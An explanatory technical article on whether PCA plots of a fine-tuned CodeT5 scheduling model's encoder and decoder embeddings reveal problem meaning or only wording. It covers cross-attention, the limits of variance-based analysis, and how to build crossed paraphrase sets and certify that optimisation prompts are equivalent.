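# Using PCA on encoder and decoder embeddings to check whether a code-generating language model tracks problem semantics

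## What the check asks and the parts it uses

A code-generating language model is a neural network that takes a description of a problem in ordinary language and writes a program to solve it. Along the way, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors, that researchers can inspect. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that reduces each vector to a few coordinates, usually two, so that each description can be plotted as a point. Researchers use these plots to check whether the model responds to the problem itself or to the way it is worded.

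Take three descriptions, or prompts, for a factory scheduling program. A data file supplies the same machines, routes and durations for all three.

- Prompt A: "Schedule 5 jobs on 5 machines and minimise makespan. Job 2 must start before job 4."
- Prompt B: "Our workshop has five machines and five orders waiting. Order two has to get under way earlier than order four. Find the timetable that clears the last order soonest."
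- Prompt C: "Schedule 5 jobs on 5 machines and minimise makespan. Job 2 must start after job 4."

Makespan is the time at which the last job finishes, so A and B call for the same program although they share almost no words. A and C differ by only one word, but no program can be right for both. The question is whether A lies closer to B or to C in the model's vectors. In *Language Models for Business Optimisation* (2023), Amarasinghe, Nguyen and colleagues tuned a code model on longer prompts of this kind and plotted its vectors to see how it responded to different descriptions.

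### Meaning and wording

Here, the meaning of a prompt is the set of programs that would correctly answer it, and two prompts have the same meaning when their sets are identical. This definition doesn't depend on the model, so a person can decide which prompts share a meaning before computing any vectors. The set can include programs that look different. For example, one correct answer to A might name its variables `start` and `end`, while another names them `s` and `e` and puts the constraints in a different order.

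Applying the definition requires a way to judge programs. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran each generated program through a solver (software that searches for the best schedule) and compared the result with the known solution. This is much better than comparing program text, but it can fail to detect a missing rule. With some durations, the best schedule starts job 2 before job 4 even without the rule, so a program that omits it is wrongly judged to match A. The test data must therefore use durations for which omitting the rule changes the best schedule.

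Some prompts are ambiguous, so whoever labels them must choose a meaning. For example, a job's tardiness is how late it finishes, or zero if it is on time. "Minimise tardiness" could mean minimising the largest tardiness of any job or a weighted sum over all jobs, and Amarasinghe and colleagues define both objectives.

Wording covers the prompt's words, their order, its length and its template. A template is fixed text that recurs across many prompts, with slots for the details. Length counts because B is nearly twice as long as A, and that alone can make their vectors differ.

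### The encoder, the decoder and cross-attention

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. A rare word such as "makespan" may become several tokens. Each token enters the network as a vector from a fixed table, and each layer then revises that vector. In the PCA check, "embedding" means the vectors that come out of the layers, though the word can also refer to the table entry.

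CodeT5 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a convenient example because the encoder, which reads the input, is separate from the decoder, which writes the output. It is old and small by 2026 standards, but researchers still use it. *CodeT5-RNN* (2026), for example, takes its vectors from the encoder of a version with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. CodeT5 is a transformer, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

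The encoder reads the whole prompt and turns its tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, one per token. In every layer, a mechanism called self-attention lets each position draw information from any other. After a few layers, the vector at the token "job" can carry information about which job it is and what has to happen before it. If "before" and "after" take one token each, prompts A and C enter the encoder with identical vectors at every position except the one where those words differ. Any difference in the encoder's output at the other positions comes from self-attention.

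The decoder writes the program one token at a time. In each layer, self-attention gathers information from the program tokens so far, using a mask that excludes later ones. Cross-attention then brings in information from the encoder's vectors, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

Cross-attention is the only route by which the prompt reaches the program. Suppose the decoder has written the line that compares the starting times of jobs 2 and 4 as far as the inequality sign. A learned matrix turns the decoder's current vector into a query $q$. Two other learned matrices turn each encoder vector $z_i$ into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of $q$ with each key gives a score for each prompt token, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values. For many queries at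 once, with the vectors stacked as rows of matrices, Vaswani and colleagues write

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. If the weight on "before" is high, information from that position flows into the choice between "<" and ">". Real models run several such operations in parallel, each with its own matrices.

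The encoder's vectors depend only on the prompt and are complete before the first program token is generated. The decoder's vectors also depend on the program so far, so two of them can be close together on a plot because the programs contain similar text. Many code generators have only a decoder, which processes both the prompt and the program, so the check needs different vectors for these models.

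Amarasinghe and colleagues give the size of their model's embeddings as 512 × 1024, which fits one vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 512 token positions. CodeT5 was trained on inputs of at most 512 tokens, according to *Dr. Boot* (2025). Embeddings of this size contain 524,288 numbers for one prompt, too many to inspect directly.

### Fine-tuning and the template

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of one task. The starting point for the scheduling model was a version of CodeT5 with 770 million parameters. Salesforce's *CodeT5 (large-size model pretrained with NTP objective on Python)*, the model card for that version, describes its earlier training: the model learned to fill in masked stretches of code and then to predict the next token of Python files. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that this material contains no scheduling formulations of the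 sort they wanted, so they supplied pairs of prompts and target programs. For each pair, training compares the model's predictions with the target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1},x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the tokens of the target program and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right token.

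The loss depends only on those probabilities. A model can lower it by using any regularity in the prompts that helps predict the next token, even one that has little to do with the problem. Most accidental regularities don't hold throughout a large and varied training set, but many do hold across a few hundred prompts from one template.

This can happen with the scheduling data. The authors wrote 100 problem descriptions and combined each with nine fixed instructions, each for one section of the program. This gave 900 prompts, 70% of which were used for training. A model could do much of the task by recognising the nine instruction strings, and the held-out test prompts would not reveal this because they come from the same 900. Each instruction's meaning always appears in the same wording, so a model could succeed on the test prompts by learning either the meaning or the wording.

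There is some reason to expect the wording to come first. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and that features learned early, or common in the training data, account for more of the variance in the vectors. A fixed string in every ninth prompt is both simple and common. But their evidence comes from controlled experiments on artificial data, and nobody has shown the same for a fine-tuned code model, so it is only a reason to suspect the template.

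### Principal component analysis

Suppose we have one vector of $p$ numbers for each of $n$ prompts. (Reducing 512 vectors per prompt to one takes a further step, such as averaging.) These vectors are the rows $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of a matrix $X$. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) sets out the method as follows.

1. Centre the vectors: compute the mean vector $\bar{x}$ and subtract it from every row. Call the result $X^*$.
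2. Form the covariance matrix $S=\frac{1}{n-1}X^{*T}X^*$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate across the prompts, and the other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $S$, the unit vectors $a_k$ for which $Sa_k=\lambda_k a_k$, and put them in order of their eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, largest first. These directions are the principal components.
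4. Project each centred vector onto the leading directions. The score of prompt $i$ on component $k$ is $t_{ik}=(x_i-\bar{x})\cdot a_k$, and the usual plot puts prompt $i$ at the point $(t_{i1},t_{i2})$.

PCA uses eigenvectors to find the direction along which the prompts spread out most. The variance of the scores along a unit vector $a$ is $a^TSa$. Maximising this subject to $a^Ta=1$ gives $Sa=\lambda a$, so $a$ is an eigenvector of $S$ and the variance is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction of greatest spread, and the one with the next largest is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first.

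The share of the total variance that component $k$ accounts for, its explained variance, is

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\operatorname{tr}(S)}=\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_p},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(S)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $S$. For a plot of two components the figure to report is $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/\operatorname{tr}(S)$. If it is low, most of the differences between the prompts are missing from the picture.

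Projection can shrink the distance between two points but never stretch it, so prompts far apart on the plot have different vectors. Prompts that fall on the same spot may still be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out, so an overlap between A and C does not show that the encoder has lost the difference between "before" and "after". Left and right have no meaning because the sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary, so different software may produce mirror images.

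The four steps take in $X$ but no labels showing which prompts share a meaning or a template. The analyst colours the points afterwards, by meaning or by wording. If meaning and wording are correlated in the prompt set, both plots will look equally tidy. PCA also ranks directions by variance, whatever its source. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, calls the belief that large variance marks important structure a "strong, and sometimes, incorrect assumption".

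### Present, dominant, used

A team that shows a coloured plot may want it to support any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the meaning is *present* in the vectors, so that one could recover from them whether the prompt meant "before" or "after", however it was phrased. The standard test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from some prompts' vectors and tested on others. A stronger claim is that meaning *dominates*, so that differences in meaning account for more of the vectors' total spread than differences in wording do. PCA is most directly relevant to this claim. People usually care about a third claim, that the model *uses* the meaning when it writes the program. If it does, changing the relevant part of the vectors should change the program to match, for example by turning the "<" between two starting times into a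 ">".

Reading a property with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it, because later layers may never draw on it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3 14B. A linear readout often recovered the relation between a concept and its parent category reasonably well, but the directions it found gave only weak control over the words the model predicted.

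Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those vectors, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

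The share of variance a property explains is also a poor guide to whether a model uses it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network got both right on every held-out example. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and no clear trace of the hard one. If a code model treats template as the easy property and meaning as the hard one, its plot will show clusters by template even when the model uses meaning to write correct programs.

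## The scheduling study that plotted encoder and decoder embeddings

The scheduling study by Amarasinghe, Nguyen, Sun and Alahakoon, first posted in 2023 and revised in April 2025, seems to contain a real case of a code model relying on something its PCA plot doesn't show. A factory that wants to use a solver usually needs an expert to turn its scheduling problem into a formal model. The authors fine-tuned a small code model to do that job. The PCA plots are a short part of their analysis, but they are worth a close look because the authors also measured how often the code model's programs were correct.

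### The data and the model

The model writes constraint programs. A constraint program doesn't describe how to search for a schedule. It declares the unknowns (such as the start time of every operation), the conditions they must meet and the quantity to minimise, and a solver does the searching. For example, when operation $u$ of job $j$ and operation $v$ of job $k$ need the same machine, the program must contain a constraint equivalent to

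$$s_{ju} \ge e_{kv} \;\lor\; s_{kv} \ge e_{ju},$$

where $s$ is a start time and $e$ an end time. One of the operations has to end before the other starts.

Each of the 100 scheduling descriptions comes with a Python program that the authors wrote by hand using the constraint library CPMpy. The descriptions differ in the number of jobs and machines, in the objective (makespan, several kinds of tardiness, total flow time) and in extra rules. One such rule puts the second task of job two before the second task of every other job. Some descriptions give certain durations in minutes and the rest in seconds, so the program has to convert them. Much of the remaining text is almost identical across descriptions, including sentences about random routes, a maximum duration of 20 and printing the solution.

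A complete program is 1,200 to 1,800 tokens long, more than the model can handle at once. The researchers therefore split each program into nine modules, including the imports, utility functions, constraints, objective and visualisation. They request each module with its own instruction, a suffix such as "[DEFINE CONSTRAINTS]" added to the description. The system then joins the nine outputs into one program.

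The 2025 revision adds two datasets. One comes from a real-world scheduling case and combines 50 descriptions with 16 instructions to make 800 prompts. The other contains 288 linear-programming problems, in which the program must minimise or maximise a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits.

The weights that the authors fine-tuned were probably not trained with reinforcement learning. The authors call their starting model CodeRL and credit its ability partly to this method, in which the model gets feedback on whether its programs pass tests. But their configuration table lists a CodeT5 checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), and Salesforce mentions no reinforcement learning in its account of how it trained that checkpoint.

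The checkpoint's training in next-token prediction may have made the scheduling instructions in the suffix easy to learn. In *CodeRL* (2022), this stage cuts each code sample at a random point between 10% and 90% of its length. The encoder gets the text before the cut and the decoder has to produce the rest. The model had therefore already been trained to use the encoder's vectors to predict what came next, and the most useful part of the encoder's input would often have been the end, which is where the scheduling instructions are.

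### How often the programs were correct

In the solver test, an answer that matched the known solution was a success, a wrong answer was a failure and a program that didn't run was an exception.

The programs generate their own job durations at random, using a fixed seed so that every run produces the same numbers. But a program that draws its random numbers in a different order will get different durations, so it may fail the test even if all its constraints are right.

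The authors trained with three batch sizes (the number of examples the model sees between weight updates) and for one to eight epochs (passes through the training data). These are the results for the dataset with nine instructions:

| Batch size | Epochs | Training loss | Success, training data | Success, test data | Failure, test data | Exception, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0056 | 16% | 25% | 30% | 45% |
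| 1 | 2 | 0.0068 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0038 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.0008 | 96% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0363 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0027 | 44% | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0014 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.0008 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4474 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0043 | 24% | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0017 | 97% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
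| 4 | 8 | 0.0010 | 97% | 95% | 0% | 5% |

With a batch size of 2 and at least four epochs, every test program gave the correct answer. All the test rates are multiples of 5%, and the training rates fit multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the authors split the data by description, with 70 descriptions for training and 20 for testing. A score of 100% would then mean 20 correct programs out of 20, built from 180 modules. The result is impressive, but the sample is small. A model with a true success rate of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

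A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model misinterpreted the problem. With a batch size of 1, success went from 25% after one epoch to zero after two and four, then to 95% after eight. In the runs with zero success, every program raised an exception, and the authors report that small errors in the code stopped many programs from running. A single bad line in any of the nine modules can make a program fail. Loss predicts success poorly here because it averages over tokens. The run with a loss of 0.0038 solved none of the test problems, although the run with a higher loss of 0.0056 solved a quarter of them.

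The authors take the similar scores on training and test data as evidence that the model did not overfit. That is fair for new combinations of jobs, objectives and rules. But the test descriptions reuse many of the same sentences, so we can't infer from the scores how the model would handle a description like prompt B.

The linear programs were harder. The two success rates compared for them are 72% and 43%.

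### What the authors saw in the plots

The PCA plots came from an investigation of variety in the data. Four kinds of module accounted for most of the training loss: those that define the model, the constraints, the objective and the solution. The authors suspected that these modules varied more from problem to problem. To check, they grouped the target programs with a growing self-organising map, which places similar items near each other on a grid and enlarges the grid as needed. The four difficult modules had either more clusters or less evenly filled ones. The authors then applied PCA to the encoder and decoder embeddings to see how the model responded to different descriptions.

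In the 2023 version, they report that the encoder plot shows no clusters by instruction. They say this is because prompts with different instructions differ only in the suffix. The nine prompts made from one description share nearly all their text, while prompts with the same instruction can describe quite different factories.

The decoder plot does show some clusters. The points for imports form a single cluster, as do those for visualisation, because these modules are much the same for every problem. The points for constraints, utility functions and solutions form several clusters or lie on their own, because these modules depend on the description. Some clusters for different modules overlap, which the authors attribute to shared variables.

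The 2025 revision has an encoder plot and a decoder plot for each of the three datasets. It is less clear on the most important point, whether the encoder embeddings cluster by instruction, because it replaces the plain statement that they do not with an ambiguous sentence. The revision also attributes overlap to shared tokens. The linear-programming plots need particular care because the model got many of those problems wrong. Marking each point as a success or a failure would show whether successes and failures fall in different places.

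The change from shared variables to shared tokens matters when judging whether the embeddings capture meaning. A shared variable could bring two modules together because both deal with the same quantity, such as a job's end time, while a shared token could do so merely because the same name appears in both. In this data, both explanations apply to the same modules, since a module that refers to the end time also contains its name. Renaming the variables in some of the programs would help to separate the explanations.

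The 2023 version also states that PCA brings together "similar characters" (presumably characteristics) in the descriptions and programs. This overstates what PCA does, which is to place two prompts close together if their vectors are similar along the plotted directions. The check is supposed to find out whether prompts with similar content have similar vectors, so this can't be assumed.

The scheduling study uses the plots to describe how the prompts and the generated modules vary, and it relies on the solver to measure correctness. Its conclusion that the model can pick up complicated requirements from a description is based on the programs the model wrote and their output. The study doesn't claim that the plots prove the model understands scheduling, so citing them as evidence that the model tracks meaning is a stronger claim than the study makes.

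### Why the encoder must carry the instruction

At least for the best models, the success rates rule out the possibility that the encoder ignores the instruction, even though the encoder plot from 2023 might seem to show this.

If the same description is given two different suffixes, one asking for the imports and one for the constraints, the correct outputs are completely different, and only the suffix determines which is correct. The decoder never receives the suffix directly. It starts every program from the same fixed token, whatever the prompt. For a smaller model in the CodeT5 family, a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face sets this to the padding token. When the decoder generates the first token, it can therefore get information about which module to write only through cross-attention.

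Write $Z(d,s)$ for the encoder's full set of vectors for description $d$ with suffix $s$. The probability of a program $y$ depends on the prompt only through these vectors:

$$p(y \mid d,s)=f\big(y,\,Z(d,s)\big).$$

If the encoder produced the same vectors for two suffixes, so that $Z(d,s)=Z(d,s')$, the decoder would have the same probability distribution over programs for both. A decoder that always chose the most likely token would write the same module twice, and at least one would be wrong. If all nine suffixes produced the same vectors, at most one module in nine could be right. The best models produced complete, working programs for every test description, so their encoder vectors must have contained the instruction in a form the decoder could use.

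So the encoder's vectors contain the instruction, and the model uses it. If the 2023 account of the plot is right, the vectors still don't cluster by instruction along the first two principal components.

This is unsurprising because the instruction carries little information. Picking one option out of nine takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits, while the encoder's output contains half a million numbers. The decoder may also need the instruction only briefly. In the paper's example program, parts start with comments such as "# imports" and "# data preparation". Once the decoder has written such a comment, its own output identifies the module it is working on.

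A made-up example shows how PCA could leave out the instruction. Suppose each prompt's vector is the sum of one part that depends on the description and another that depends on the suffix. The description part has a variance of 10 along each of two directions, and the suffix part has a variance of 1 along a third direction at right angles to both. The first two principal components then depend only on the description and account for 20/21, or about 95%, of the total variance. On the plot, the nine prompts from each description fall on the same point, even though each suffix has a different third coordinate.

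If something like this happened in the scheduling model, the nine prompts from each description should lie close together on the encoder plot. Recolouring the points by description would test this without new computation. The method of reducing 512 vectors to one could also have hidden the instruction, because a suffix of a few tokens has little weight in an average over a long prompt.

The argument doesn't show that the model understands what an instruction means, since recognising the nine fixed strings would be enough. The same reasoning applies to the description. To write the right constraints, the decoder needs the number of jobs, the objective and any special rule, and it can get these only from the encoder. But if a rule always appears in much the same words, recognising the phrase would again be enough.

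### Which model the authors plotted

The paper doesn't identify the checkpoint used for the plots. The caption describes the model only as fine-tuned, and the paper reports twelve training settings with success rates from zero to 100%. The argument from perfect success applies directly only if the plots come from one of the two settings that solved every test problem.

According to the decoder plot's caption, the decoder embeddings depend on the generated programs. If so, the separate clusters for imports and visualisation mean that the plotted model wrote different modules for different instructions. Its encoder must then have passed the instruction on, whatever the model's success rate. This inference would fail if the embeddings came from feeding the decoder the reference programs, because their text would separate the modules even for a model that ignored the suffix.

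The ambiguous sentence in the 2025 revision may mean that the encoder plots do show clusters by instruction. If so, those plots are consistent with the model's behaviour. The argument that the encoder carries the instruction would still hold, but the scheduling study would no longer be an example of a plot that fails to show it. Publishing the coordinates with each point's description and instruction would show whether the points cluster by instruction.

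### What a reader would need to interpret the plots

The authors don't report how much of the variance the two plotted components explain. If the components explain 95%, the lack of clusters by instruction means that the suffix has little effect on the vectors overall. But if they explain only 10%, the lack of clusters is weak evidence of this, because the instruction could account for much of the other 90%.

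The paper also omits the method used to reduce an array of 512 × 1024 numbers to a single point. The options include averaging the token vectors, choosing one position, or laying all the numbers end to end. In the last case, the same suffix would occupy different coordinates after a short description than after a long one, which could break up any clustering by instruction. The same encoder output could therefore produce different plots depending on the method.

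The paper does not plot the model's embeddings before fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell which patterns came from the scheduling data. Salesforce had already trained the CodeRL checkpoint on code in six programming languages and on a large additional collection of Python. A model with that training may well give import lines and constraint definitions different vectors before it sees any scheduling prompts. The paper does include untuned CodeRL's output for one description, an incomplete script with a long nest of loops, but this does not show what its vectors looked like. The comparison would be easy to make because the checkpoint is public. The program-repair work in *Dr. Boot* starts from the same checkpoint.

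The plots group the points by instruction, which contains little information about the scheduling problem. All the points for the constraints module belong to one group, whether the objective is the shortest makespan or the lowest weighted tardiness, and whether job two has to come first or last. The several clusters of constraint modules in the decoder plot could correspond to different objectives, rules or program lengths. Colouring the points by each of these would help to distinguish the possibilities.

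The plots couldn't separate meaning from wording, because the dataset has no systematic paraphrases. Nearly every description follows the authors' pattern, starting with the number of jobs and machines, then giving the routes, durations and objective. The dataset has no pair like prompts A and B, which ask for the same program in different words, so nobody can check whether such a pair would land closer together than one like A and C. Testing that would require writing new prompts.

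## Building prompts in which meaning and wording vary separately

Amarasinghe and colleagues gave each of their nine instructions one fixed wording, so even nine tight clusters on the encoder plot could reflect either the instructions' meaning or their wording. More prompts from the same template wouldn't help, because the new points would fall in the same nine clusters under either explanation.

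A simple model shows what is missing. Let $x_{mw}$ be the vector for a prompt with meaning $m$ in wording $w$, and suppose that meaning and wording each add something to it:

$$x_{mw}=\mu+a_m+b_w+\varepsilon_{mw},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\varepsilon_{mw}$ is whatever the other terms leave out. If each meaning comes in only one wording, the data reveal only the sum $a_m+b_w$, and any division of that sum between the two terms fits equally well. Now suppose every meaning appears in every wording. Averaging over the wordings gives each meaning the same contribution from $b$, so the difference between two meanings' averages is $a_m-a_{m'}$ plus noise. Averaging over the meanings isolates the wording in the same way. A prompt set with this property is called crossed.

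### Writing every combination

The meanings come first, then the wording styles, and then a prompt for every combination. The example below has two objectives. One is makespan. The other is total weighted tardiness,

$$\sum_j w_j\max(0,\,C_j-d_j),$$

where $C_j$ is the time at which job $j$ finishes, $d_j$ is its due date and $w_j$ is the cost of each hour it is late. Each objective comes with one of two precedence rules, that job 2 starts before job 4 or that it starts after. That makes four meanings. The data file supplies the due dates and weights along with the durations.

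| Style | Makespan | Total weighted tardiness |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | Schedule 5 jobs on 5 machines and minimise makespan. Job 2 must start *before/after* job 4. | Schedule 5 jobs on 5 machines and minimise total weighted tardiness. Job 2 must start *before/after* job 4. |
| Workshop | Our workshop has five machines and five orders waiting. Order two has to get under way *earlier/later* than order four. Find the timetable that clears the last order soonest. | Our workshop has five machines and five orders waiting. Order two has to get under way *earlier/later* than order four. Find the timetable with the lowest total of hourly late fees. |
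| Textbook | Given five jobs and five machines, find a schedule in which the start of job 2 *precedes/follows* that of job 4 and the largest completion time is as small as possible. | Given five jobs and five machines, find a schedule in which the start of job 2 *precedes/follows* that of job 4 and the weighted sum of tardiness is as small as possible. |

Each cell holds two prompts, one for each italicised word, so the table contains twelve, including prompts A, B and C from the opening example. The twelve points should form four groups of three if meaning organises the vectors, or three groups of four if wording does. The result could also be mixed, for example with points grouped by objective but not by precedence rule. The table can reveal this because it pairs each objective with each rule.

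### Changing the meaning with one word

The two prompts in each cell are a hard test for a model that responds mainly to wording, since they share all their words but one. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, built a test from the same ingredients. Each item has an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $d$ that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. A model passes the item if

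$$D(a,p)<\min\{D(a,d),\,D(p,d)\},$$

where $D$ is the distance between two vectors after scaling each to length one. Prompts A, B and C form such a triplet, with B as the paraphrase and C as the distractor.

The researchers ran the test at every layer of general language models and of models trained to place similar texts together. The models trained for similarity were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a named entity, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as which of two things is the subject. Swapping "before" for "after" changes a relation, so a code model's encoder may well fail on A, B and C too. A failure would show only that shared words affect the distances more than shared meaning does.

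The one-word change has a weakness of its own. In the terse style, "before" always goes with one meaning and "after" with the other, so the vectors could separate the two meanings just because the words are different. Swapping the job numbers fixes this:

- "Job 2 must start before job 4" means the same as "Job 4 must start after job 2".
- "Job 2 must start after job 4" means the same as "Job 4 must start before job 2".

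Each meaning now appears once with each word and once with each order of the numbers, so the meaning can't be inferred from either feature alone. The set also includes new pairs such as "Job 2 must start before job 4" and "Job 4 must start before job 2", which contain the same words but contradict each other.

### Certifying that two prompts mean the same

A paraphrase can easily change the problem by accident. A first draft of the workshop prompt might have asked for "the timetable with the lowest late fees". If the fee is a flat charge for each late order, an order ten hours late costs no more than one an hour late, so the draft has a different objective from the terse version. An encoder that placed the two far apart would be correctly separating different problems, but the analyst would count this as an error.

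To catch such mistakes, a second person can write a reference program from the paraphrase alone. The team then runs this program and the original's reference program on the same data files and compares the optimal values. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) shows how this comparison can miss real differences between problems and also report false ones.

In their first example, a workshop earns $50 on a desk and $30 on a bookshelf. Each takes one of the 100 available machine hours, and the workshop can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is to make 100 desks, with or without the limit on bookshelves, so two different problems have the same optimum. Their second example is a purchasing problem with costs in dollars in one version and cents in the other. The best purchases are the same, but the optimal values are 480 and 48,000.

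As with a missing precedence rule, the right data would reveal the missing limit. If a bookshelf earned $60, the best plan with the limit would be 70 bookshelves and 30 desks, and the best plan without it would be 100 bookshelves. Two prompts have different meanings if their optimal schedules differ for even one file, but matching schedules on any number of files don't prove that the prompts have the same meaning.

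The dollars-and-cents example also raises the question of what has to match. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) separates several senses in which two optimisation models can agree: they may allow the same solutions, rank them in the same order, reach the same optimal value or have the same set of optimal solutions. Agreement in one sense doesn't generally guarantee agreement in another. When a prompt asks for a schedule, the set of optimal schedules has to match for every data file that could accompany the prompt.

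In practice, matching optima are decent evidence that a formulation is correct. In *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), three experts checked 128 formulations written by language models. Of the 120 that matched the reference optimum, three were structurally wrong. That error rate is tolerable for a benchmark score, but a crossed set has so few meanings that one wrong label can distort the result.

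A proof is better where one is feasible. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's method checks two conditions. Write $C_A(x)$ for the statement that solution $x$ satisfies the constraints of problem A, and $O_A(x)$ for the objective value of $x$, and similarly for B. For all $x$ and $y$,

$$C_A(x)\leftrightarrow C_B(x),$$

$$C_A(x)\land C_A(y)\;\Rightarrow\;\big[O_A(x)\le O_A(y)\leftrightarrow O_B(x)\le O_B(y)\big].$$

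The first condition is that both problems allow the same solutions, and the second is that those solutions rank in the same order in both. Problems that meet both conditions have the same optimal solutions. A logic solver searches for a counterexample to each condition, and if none exists, both conditions are proved. The method correctly classified 2,173 of 2,178 pairs of linear problems, including 241 of the 243 pairs in which one version lacked a constraint that had no effect on the observed optimum.

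Applying this method to scheduling first requires a language model to match the variables in the two programs, and any mistake in the matching affects the verdict. The proof covers only one problem size, such as five jobs on five machines. The CPMpy programs from the scheduling study would also need translating into a form the checker accepts. A proof that two programs are equivalent doesn't establish that either one implements its prompt correctly, so the second person's independent reading is still necessary.

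No algorithm can decide in every case whether two ordinary programs are equivalent, so teams usually rely on tests, which can miss bugs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs that had passed all the official tests on AtCoder, a programming-contest site. One coding agent's new tests exposed bugs in 589 of them. To confirm each bug, the researchers required eight independently written solutions to agree on the right output and a separate program to confirm that the input was legal. The reference solutions were sometimes wrong too, and the researchers withdrew 125 suspected bugs after polling a larger sample of accepted programs.

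A team can measure the quality of its tests by deliberately breaking the reference program. For the prompts in the table, it would delete the precedence rule, reverse it, or swap one objective for the other, and confirm each time that at least one data file gives a different optimum. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) applies this idea to whole applications, with an average of 74 broken versions each. Even the test suites that frontier coding agents wrote caught fewer than 60% of the broken versions, so it is risky to assume that agent-generated data files are adequate.

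### Using program outputs to measure distance in meaning

Two problems are either equivalent or not, but those that aren't can differ in meaning by a little or a lot. Reversing one precedence rule changes a scheduling problem less than replacing its objective and all its rules. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) measures such differences without using the model under test, by comparing what programs compute.

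The programs are arithmetic formulas in one variable, with up to six operations. The researchers ran each program on the same evenly spaced inputs and treated the list of outputs as a vector. They rescaled each vector to mean zero and standard deviation one, then used PCA to reduce it to 32 numbers. The semantic distance between two programs is the distance between their reduced vectors. PCA is applied here to the programs' outputs, not to a neural network's internal vectors. A second distance, computed from the programs' syntax trees, measures how differently they are written.

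With both distances, the researchers could vary behaviour and form separately and see a difference that a single measure of novelty would have hidden. The models' success rate stayed at 13.1% on programs that behaved unlike any in the training data, but fell from 18.8% to 13.0% on programs with unfamiliar syntax.

Two programs can have a semantic distance of zero without being equivalent. Rescaling removes differences in size, so the programs $x$ and $x+x$ have the same position even though their outputs differ for every input except zero. The researchers handle equivalence separately, by requiring identical outputs at every input in a bounded range. They also note that the approach is hard to extend to general-purpose languages, where programs can loop forever or change stored data.

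Scheduling programs pose another difficulty, because many schedules can share the same optimal makespan and the solver may return any of them. One solution is to give every program the same list of candidate schedules and record which ones it accepts and the objective value it assigns to each. Prompts A and C would then get different vectors even if their optimal makespans were equal. The list should include schedules that break exactly one rule, since random schedules would break so many rules that nearly every program would reject them.

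### Rewriting programs for the decoder

The decoder analysis requires a crossed set of programs as well as prompts, with several versions of each program that look different but do the same thing.

*Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) generates such versions automatically. Earlier work mostly used simple rewrites, such as renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. In *Auto-SPT*, a language model proposed 20 new kinds of rewrite and wrote code to carry out each one. Unit tests on 1,000 programs then checked whether the rewritten versions still worked. The number of programs rewritten successfully ranged from 11 for one kind of rewrite to 840 for another, partly because some kinds apply to few programs.

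Models that detect equivalent code scored the rewritten programs as very different from the originals. On a scale from zero (equivalent) to one (different), a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT, an older code model, gave the rewrites an average score of 0.947, compared with 0.243 for rewrites from earlier work. For EmbeddingGemma, a newer text-embedding model, the averages were 0.803 and 0.285. These are worst cases, because the search kept whichever rewrites the detector scored as most different. Many of the rewrites are also contorted; some, for example, replace simple arithmetic with chains of modular operations. A decoder that separates such a program from the original may simply be reacting to how unnatural the code is.

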